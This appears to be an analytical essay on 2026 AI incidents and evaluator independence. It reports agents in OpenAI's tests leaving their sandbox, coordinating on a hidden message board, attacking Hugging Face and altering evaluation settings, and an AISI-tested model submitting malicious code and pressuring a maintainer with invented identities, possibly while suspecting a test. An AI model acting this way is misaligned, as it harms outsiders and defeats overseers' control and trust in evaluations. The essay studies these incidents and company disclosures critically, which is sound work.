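OpenAI's omissions about the weeks before the attack are harder to excuse. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after agent activity had caused an outage. Its staff closed some of the gaps, wiped the message board as a side effect of rebuilding the affected server, and restarted the cybersecurity tests. Agents had a new board running by 8 July and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July.

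OpenAI's statement of 21 July included none of this. OpenAI wrote that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both claims are defensible if read narrowly. OpenAI had meant the environment to be isolated, and its team did find the agents, but only eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

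OpenAI said in August that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Whoever wrote the July statement may not have known either, which would make the omission a failure of internal communication rather than concealment. The 5 July incident is different because the security team had dealt with it only two weeks earlier.

OpenAI also gave slightly different accounts of whether it should have responded to the early signs sooner. In its 37-page technical report, OpenAI (2026) wrote that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted by Forlini. In a blog post published the same day, the company wrote "should have", which, unlike the report's wording, admits a mistake.

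In July, OpenAI promised to share more details once its investigation was complete. It was still working with a software supplier to fix a previously unknown flaw that the agents had exploited, and publishing the technical details too early could have helped other attackers. That risk doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't mention the warning signs that staff had seen in May, which would have been of no use to an attacker. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its blog post (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face had the simpler task because it was the victim and had less to be embarrassed about.

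### OpenAI's own research computers

Later accounts cast doubt on one of the seven bullet points, dated 28 July, in which OpenAI wrote that it had not identified any other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. Eight days later, at Black Hat, its staff described a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that had continued after that attack. According to the August post, between 13 and 19 July agents worked their way to full administrator access on a cluster that supported OpenAI's research.

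The bullet point comes just before one about accounts on outside services, so OpenAI may have been thinking only of harm to other companies. Or it may not yet have understood what had happened on its own network. Either way, a reader in late July would have concluded that the worst was already public.

By November OpenAI had disclosed more. It said, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, that on 19 July five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. This matters to anyone relying on scores from those test runs.

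OpenAI set the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. The investigators could examine the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven specific questions, but they could not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, the quality of its safeguards or the conduct of its own inquiry. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for its claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

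Within its scope, the investigation benefited from taking longer than planned. OpenAI had invited the team for two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the last visit they discovered that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Until then they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

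METR disclosed another influence on the report besides OpenAI's right to redact it. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which sentences are softer as a result, though few organisations would have disclosed the influence.

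Forlini also noticed that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, and the company did not answer her question about this. The instructions matter because they could show how far OpenAI had encouraged the agents to look for unusual routes, and because badly written instructions turned out to partly explain a British incident later that month.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

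On 28 July the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI published its account about a week later. Willison (2026), a blog on software and AI, linked to it on 5 August with the comment "It happened again."

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code.

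The actions occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Even the 21% isn't a reliable rate, because some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

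AISI disclosed that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do. It said that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and that in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It added that none of this fully explained the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

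A few phrases still favour AISI. It wrote, correctly, that it had contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery, but the agents had started three days earlier. It also wrote that it had found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged further down that some actions had a "limited real-world effect". The document includes both of the less flattering facts, so a careful reader could find them without waiting for a journalist or a later report.

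AISI took a week to publish because it first told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with the site to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. It also told other affected parties. Publishing sooner would have drawn attention to malicious material that was still online.

AISI's main open question in August was whether the agent understood that its targets were real. It called the evidence mixed and said its analysis was continuing. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This weakens the most charitable explanation, that the model thought it was playing a game, but doesn't rule it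 out, because a model that suspects a test may not believe what it reads about the target.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may be due to better behaviour or to better recognition of tests.

In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and AISI each admitted something that counted against itself, which makes the combined account more believable. Anthropic could have put all the blame on AISI's permissive settings, and AISI could have blamed the model and said less about the faulty instructions. Judging by the published findings, the October assessment added to the August account without overturning it.

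### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report raised a different problem because it was not written in an emergency. The company had been measuring the risk all along and had months to decide how to describe it.

Anthropic published its 186-page risk report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research, meaning AI that does AI research, as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise have been.

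Anthropic also wrote a private version, which it let METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public wording was "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

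Anthropic's public wording matched its best guess, so it was not false, but it presented as plain fact something the company had reason to think only a little more likely than not. When METR later measured the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores, its 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty around Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was about as wide, the chance that the true figure was below two was only about 54%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would raise that chance somewhat.

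Readers also could not tell from the wording how close the estimate was to 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is equally true of 1.2 and 1.97. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His forecast may have been older than the risk report, so it does not prove that the wording misled him, but the wording would not have corrected his forecast.

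In Anthropic's defence, it was not hiding the trend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that AI's growing role in building its successors was his first concern, and called on the industry to slow down. "Roughly two" would also not have told readers whether Anthropic's best guess was above or below two. But Anthropic could have written that the figure was probably just under two and might be over, which is more or less what it wrote in private.

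Confidentiality doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic had a case for keeping its internal measurements from competitors, but an admission of doubt would not have helped anyone build a better model. In November, Anthropic could have redacted the private wording from METR's review but let METR publish it, and it is hard to see why the same sentence would have been too sensitive in August. The public version was misleading by omission, although the evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic intended that or edited the passage badly.

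Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the report's wording suggests that the test was a twofold speedup. In its review of the risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. The omission therefore mattered less for whether the models were dangerous than for whether Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

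METR (2026) had also warned Anthropic about this part of its reports in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of the February report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

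### What METR measured at Anthropic

"Twice as fast" can mean several things, and the figures that circulated in 2026 did not all measure the same one.

In July, before the risk report, METR (2026) had tried to work out how much more each Anthropic researcher was getting done. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of the job, so METR used standard economic models to convert this into total output. In one of them, called Cobb–Douglas, a researcher's output is

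output = (coding)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times the coding output multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. All of METR's models gave more than two, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

This is consistent with Anthropic's August wording. A researcher who gets twice as much done may still have to wait for computers to finish training a model, so the company as a whole speeds up by less. A reader who did not know the difference between a researcher's speedup and the company's would still have found the two figures odd together.

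For its November assessment, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving with how fast they had improved from March 2024 to October 2025. It used internal records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models.

| Figure | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | Output of each researcher, from coding tools alone | METR, July |
| Below 2 | Speed of Anthropic's research compared with no AI help | Anthropic's public report, August |
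| 1.97 | Acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's indicators | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | METR, November |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | Overall improvement on well-specified tasks | Judgement of most of the METR team, November |
| About 12 | How much faster staff felt at their own work | Informal polls at Anthropic, October |

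The benchmark figure of 1.9 is less precise than it looks. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa points out that the published interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

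METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. The staff it interviewed disagreed on the cause. One described trying many ideas that would once have taken too long to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

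Anthropic's August sentence was about the effect of AI, not progress from all causes, so the 80% matters in judging it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. On METR's central figures, "not yet by a factor of 2" might therefore still have been true in October. The comparison is rough because METR's baseline period already included some help from AI, and a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number. The calculation weakens the charge that the sentence was false, but not the criticism that it expressed no doubt.

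Press coverage then omitted some of the caveats to METR's estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports in its opening summary that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's claim covered only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily grade the result. It is unknown how far the gains extend to open-ended research.

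### The evidence Anthropic held back

METR's estimate also relied on the evidence that Anthropic had redacted. METR cautioned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it in full might therefore have led to more argument rather than a clear answer.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but a company has grounds for keeping its methods from competitors whether it fears a race or only wants to win one. METR recorded the reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

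Mowshowitz wished there had been fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any report. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full version, and backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. That would let someone outside Anthropic and METR check the conclusion without giving the details to competitors.

### Anthropic's threshold statement

Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

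The policy applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected, so Anthropic's next steps are much the same either way, but the choice affects how the August report looks. If Anthropic had relied on an observed speed-up, people would have asked whether the July models had already met the threshold, as METR thought plausible. By relying on an expected one, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without revising what it had said in August.

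But in August, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and its models were improving quickly. If the policy already covered expected speed-ups, Anthropic would have needed a reason to think the figure would stay below two, and it gave none in the public sentence.

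## 2026: safety funders who own shares in AI companies

Anthropic declared in the paperwork for its initial public offering (IPO) that its threshold had been met. It sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion, and trading began on 19 November 2026. Two of its first investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also among the largest donors to AI safety, so some of the funding for scrutiny of AI companies comes from people who invested in one.

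### Moskovitz's shares

Both men invested in May 2021, when Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, and the company named them in its announcement. Moskovitz also served as a board observer, which let him attend board meetings but not vote.

The best account of what happened to Moskovitz's Anthropic shares comes from his spokesman, as reported in the *New York Times* and reproduced by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The spokesman said that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, but he declined to name the nonprofit. The newspaper wrote that the stake would now be worth billions. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) had put it at $500 million and described the nonprofit as a vehicle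 for reinvesting the returns.

A more exact figure, $7.7 billion, began to circulate in September 2026. It comes from Bass (2026), a social media post that called on Congress to investigate Anthropic. Bass wrote that Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's grant-making foundation, held the shares and that they made up most of its portfolio.

The $7.7 billion figure may be roughly right, but it isn't confirmed. Anthropic's valuation rose about fifteenfold between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, so anyone could get close to that figure by multiplying $500 million by the rise, without seeing the foundation's accounts. That method ignores any shares the foundation sold. It also ignores dilution, which makes each existing share a smaller part of the company when Anthropic issues new ones.

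Anthropic's prospectus is unlikely to settle the matter. An American prospectus lists the holdings of directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of the voting shares, and a stake of $7.7 billion would have been less than 1% of the company. The nonprofit's tax return might settle it if the nonprofit is a private foundation, because private foundations have to list their investments every year. Its return for 2025 may not have been due until November 2026.

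If the nonprofit that holds the shares is Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants gains when Anthropic's value rises. The link to AI safety groups is much weaker if the holder is a separate nonprofit that spends its money on something else.

### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and became an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay about AI safety funding. Anthropic's announcement confirms that he led the round. The essay's figures need checking. For example, it gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. The actual total for all causes is more than $7 billion. It is unclear how many shares Tallinn still owns.

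Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where others help choose the grants. In each round, the fund asks outside recommenders to read the applications and estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Software combines their estimates into a proposed set of grants, and Tallinn and any other donors then decide what to pay.

This partly separates his grants from his investments. A recommender who doesn't own Anthropic shares has no financial reason to favour the company, and can support a group the company dislikes. But the donors still make the final decision, and applicants know whose money it is. The recommenders also come from the same small field as the applicants, which is why so many of them had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's applications.

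SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on their safety practices, shows how hard it can be to judge such a tie from outside. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is its main funder, that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and that Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings. But SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, and Anthropic may have the best practices in a poor group. The essay found no published conflict-of-interest policy at SaferAI, which could easily add a short statement about Tallinn and the adviser beside each set of ratings.

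### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which may soon make Moskovitz and Tallinn look like minor donors. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes their holdings from the IPO filing, which lists about 240 million shares for each of them. At $83 a share, the seven stakes come to about $139 billion, and 80% of that is $112 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the same figure for the pledge, so the $112 billion has a much firmer basis than the $7.7 billion.

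Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the IPO valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. When its roughly 5,300 employees donate shares, the company adds more from a class called Class N. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains from the prospectus that Class N shares carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. A charity that keeps them will gain when Anthropic does well, which would give a safety group a conflict of interest. The charity will also have almost no say in how Anthropic behaves, so influence over the company would be a weak reason for a safety group to accept that conflict.

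Nobody knows how much of this money will arrive. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The value of the pledges also changes daily. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

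The founders have not named the recipients, but AI safety is an obvious candidate. METR's ban on donations from company staff does not clearly cover money that an Anthropic employee gives to a larger funder, if that funder then independently decides to support METR.

### The Redwood grants

Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which joined METR in investigating OpenAI's agents the following summer.

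Redwood has depended on this funder since it began. Open Philanthropy recommended four early grants totalling $9.42 million, and a later one provided $10.7 million over 18 months. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is probably right, since companies have little reason to pay for it and, according to Berger, government institutes had struggled to keep their staff.

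Redwood's tax returns show how much its income depends on one funder's timetable. Its income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes this as donors stopping their contributions, but the drop may instead reflect accounting practice. Charities often record a grant that covers several years as income in the year the funder promises it, so a year between two large grants can show almost no income.

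The $36 million could make Redwood more independent for a while, at least if Coefficient Giving paid it in advance, because an organisation with several years' money in the bank can more easily risk displeasing its funder. The sum is more than twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024, but Redwood has probably grown since then, so the money won't last twelve years.

The summer investigation was of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, so a funder with an interest in Anthropic's shares would, if anything, gain from a harsh report. There is no sign that this influenced the investigators, and the pressure they disclosed was in the opposite direction. But whether a shareholding favours leniency or harshness depends on which company the evaluator is examining.

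### What a fall in the shares would cost an evaluator

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget rises and falls with their share prices. For example, a hypothetical foundation has $8 billion, half of it in one AI company's shares. It gives away 5% of its assets each year, about the minimum that American law requires of private foundations, and 1% of its grants go to an evaluator that tests the company's models. If the shares fall by 25% and nothing else changes, the evaluator's annual grant falls from $4 million to $3.5 million.

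| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the AI company | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| Other assets | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Grants each year (5%) | $400 million | $350 million |
| The evaluator's grant (1% of grants) | $4 million | $3.5 million |

The evaluator loses $0.5 million a year, an eighth of its grant, so it has a financial interest in the share price. But softening a report would protect that money only if the report would otherwise have caused the 25% fall, and very few reports move a share price that much. If a critical report lowered the price by 1%, the foundation's yearly grants would drop by $2 million and the evaluator's grant by $20,000, and hardly anybody would distort a safety assessment for that amount.

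The evaluator could lose its whole $4 million grant if its report annoyed the people at the foundation who decide on grants. That is eight times as much as it loses from the fall in the share price. Whether the foundation would cut the grant for that reason depends on what it wants, which these figures don't show. The foundation has just lost $1 billion, so it has a far stronger interest in the share price than the evaluator does. But it may still care more about safety than about its portfolio, and it could keep the evaluator's grant steady by cutting something else.

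The financial interest grows when a whole field depends on the same shares. One evaluation won't move the share price much, but a successful campaign to halt the development of more powerful models might cut it sharply, and every group the foundation supports would then lose money at the same time. The incentive is therefore stronger on the policy question of whether companies like Anthropic should be building these systems at all than on the technical finding in a single report.

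The foundation could remove most of this by selling the shares and buying a spread of unrelated investments, but it would give up any further gains. A foundation that sold a $500 million stake in Anthropic in early 2025 would have had billions less to give away by the time of the IPO. It would also have avoided the fall in November. If Anthropic's value fell all the way from $1.76 trillion to $1 trillion, the invented foundation's grants would drop to about $314 million if it kept its shares.

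### People who change sides

The connections are personal as well as financial. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 (Fortune, 2025), joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants while at Anthropic, but claims that nothing is in place to stop him. That claim is too strong, because the funder's conflict-of-interest policy covers close friends. But the policy doesn't obviously cover loyalty to a former boss, and many of Coefficient Giving's senior staff worked under Karnofsky.

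Joe Carlsmith followed him in November 2025. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led the team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. His job at Anthropic was to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained the move at length and disclosed that he had shown the text to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it.

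OpenAI's charitable foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees previously held prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving, and an Anthropic employee left for METR in 2026. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people from the companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

Still, job moves in each direction create their own conflict of interest. Someone at a funder who hopes to work for Anthropic one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and doesn't have to declare that hope. Someone who leaves Anthropic for an evaluator brings useful knowledge, but probably also has friends there and may hold shares that they can't sell until spring. Until they can sell, the evaluator should keep them away from work on Anthropic or at least disclose the shareholding in its reports.

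### Safety staff who own shares

Carlsmith's announcement started an argument about whether people who work on safety inside a company should own shares in it. One reader asked why he felt comfortable taking Anthropic shares. The reader argued that someone whose job included evaluating Claude's character should make sure they wouldn't lose a huge sum if the evaluation suggested that further training was unsafe.

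Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He planned to accept them anyway for the time being, and to reconsider once he knew the job better. He wanted to donate some of the money, but also gave personal reasons such as security, freedom and his family. He would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the job or see the shares lose value.

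He also raised a problem with making it the norm to refuse shares. Shares are a large part of what AI companies pay. If only safety staff give them up, safety jobs will pay less than others at the company, and strong researchers who care about money will work on making the models more powerful instead. A company could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash. That seems the best answer, although staff also have to please their employer to keep a cash salary.

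Another Anthropic employee defended owning shares more firmly. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. They thought the money barely affected their decisions, and that friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a high-status job distorted those decisions far more. A reader replied that people often fail to notice their own biases. This is true, and consistent with the coin-jar experiment.

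The employee's most interesting argument was that giving up their own shares would change little. Their colleagues owned far more, and much of that would go to the same causes, so those shares alone gave the employee nearly all of their altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The defence is candid, but it makes the wider problem look worse, because someone whose favoured causes will all benefit from Anthropic's shares can give away every share they own and still want the price to rise.

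Anthropic's matching scheme also rewards employees for keeping their shares until they donate them. According to the same employee, the company added three shares for each one that early employees donated, on up to half of their holdings. For later employees, it added one share for each one donated, on up to a quarter of their holdings. An early employee who donates $1 million in shares brings a charity $4 million. If the same employee sells the shares to remove a conflict and donates the cash, the charity gets $1 million at most.

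### The September attacks on METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and he named METR as an example. Within days, critics were examining METR's funding and friendships.

Bass made the broadest accusation on 14 September. He argued that METR could not risk harming Anthropic because its funders depended on Anthropic's shares, and wrote that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll". The payroll claim is wrong in any ordinary sense, since METR takes free tokens from the company but no cash. The rest of his argument depends on how much of METR's money comes from Moskovitz, and Bass greatly overstates what is known about that.

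Gyges was just as hostile two days later but made more careful claims about the money. Gyges accepts that METR seems to have mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, which had funded the organisation METR grew out of, but points to a $10 million grant from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood from the start where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. RAND may have chosen METR on its merits, as few other groups do this work. Even so, a reader who sees RAND among METR's donors would have to look up RAND's funding to learn that the grant money came from Coefficient Giving.

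Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands, and suggested that it hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This was probably the most useful suggestion in the dispute. METR would have to pay for the review and would face some embarrassment, but an outsider's list of its ties would be more convincing than its own.

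The most specific complaint was that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack was married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. METR's spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That rules out the worst case, in which an investigator examines a company while her husband helps to govern it, but it leaves open when he and OpenAI began to discuss the seat and whether she knew. Filling a board seat usually takes time, and the investigators had published their report only a few weeks before he joined. AEF-1 leaves the same gap for an evaluator's own job talks.

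Other attacks had little to do with independence from AI companies. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI evaluators with the people who advised social media companies on disinformation. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Someone's views on immigration are not evidence of whether they can measure what a model does, and government funding doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price.

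The weak attacks may have mattered as much as the well-founded ones. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives already saw the existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies, while those companies and the government were deciding whom to trust as evaluators.

### Bak-Coleman's map

By late November, Bak-Coleman (2026) had made a more systematic version of the criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which included an interactive map of the connections between AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help to start evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

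One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a group that sets safety standards for AI companies. Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy, worked at a university centre with funding from effective altruism donors, run the AI programme at a philanthropic fund and helped start a forecasting institute that also took money from such donors. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. He says the map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it, and he asks readers to tell him about mistakes.

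He argues that independence depends partly on how an arrangement looks to a reasonable outsider, and he does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. He takes his test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether an unaffiliated person who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He then asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" stood between them and their inspectors. Most people would trust those inspectors less, and Barrios and colleagues' survey suggests that he is right about how readers react.

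The comparison with oil misses an important difference, since some of these donors want the companies to slow down. It would be strange for the founder of Carboniferous Giving to ask BP to pump less oil, but Moskovitz told the *New York Times* that Anthropic and its competitors should stop racing. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said. Readers can't tell from this whether Moskovitz's nonprofit would accept a lower share price as the result.

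Guidelight also shows why people's opinions shouldn't be inferred from their organisation's ties. Its other co-founder, Steven Adler, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Whatever effect Guidelight's ties have had on its judgement, they haven't made Adler gentle with Anthropic. However, he is a former researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival, so a critic could see a conflict of interest there too.

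### How well the replies hold up

Bak-Coleman expected people to answer that some billionaires had already moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer, which cost them billions of dollars, does deal with the personal conflict, since they will not get richer if an evaluator goes easy on Anthropic. But it created an institutional conflict, because the nonprofit now has more to spend when the shares rise, and so do any AI safety groups it supports. Keeping the nonprofit's name secret makes this conflict worse, since nobody outside can check whom it funds. Selling the shares would have answered the objection much better.

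METR's defenders can point to its finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds, which one would not expect from an evaluator serving Anthropic's interests. But a finding that Anthropic's models are speeding up its research also makes the company look formidable, and investors may have liked it. METR's more routine criticisms are better evidence of independence, because they give investors no reason to buy shares. In May 2026, METR reported that Anthropic had summarised a staff survey in a way that counted one missing answer as a "no", and called this a significant issue with how the company had presented its evidence. Such findings show that METR will embarrass Anthropic over details, but they don't remove the funding conflict or show what METR would have written with different funders.

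METR tells prospective donors that it stays independent by relying on "a wide range of independent donors". Of all the replies to the structural objection, this one comes closest to answering it. If no single funder can seriously hurt an evaluator, it matters much less what any of them owns. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with deliberately moving away from the field's dominant funder, and lists the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's newer supporters.

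The reply only works if the donors are independent of one another, and a list of names can be misleading. FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which copies Open Philanthropy's grant records, lists a single grant of $28,675,000 over three years, made in September 2025. If FAR.AI counted all of it, one funder may have provided over nine-tenths of the "multi-funder" total. METR could show whether its own donors are independent by publishing what share of its income comes from each donor and which of them have large stakes in AI companies, with Coefficient Giving named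 beside the RAND grant.

When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He added that he didn't think the organisation had the same personal stakes as others in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI. His denial is fair as a description of who controls Coefficient Giving. Most of its money came from Facebook, it existed long before Anthropic, and its main donor has publicly told Anthropic to slow down. His claim about personal stakes is more doubtful, because the organisation's co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

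His denial may also become less accurate over time. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large it would become, because each prospective donor at Anthropic would decide individually. If many of them choose Coefficient Giving once they can sell their shares in the spring, much of its money could come from the staff of a company that its grantees assess. Coefficient Giving could prepare for that now by publishing how much it receives from employees of each AI company and by paying evaluators with money from other sources.

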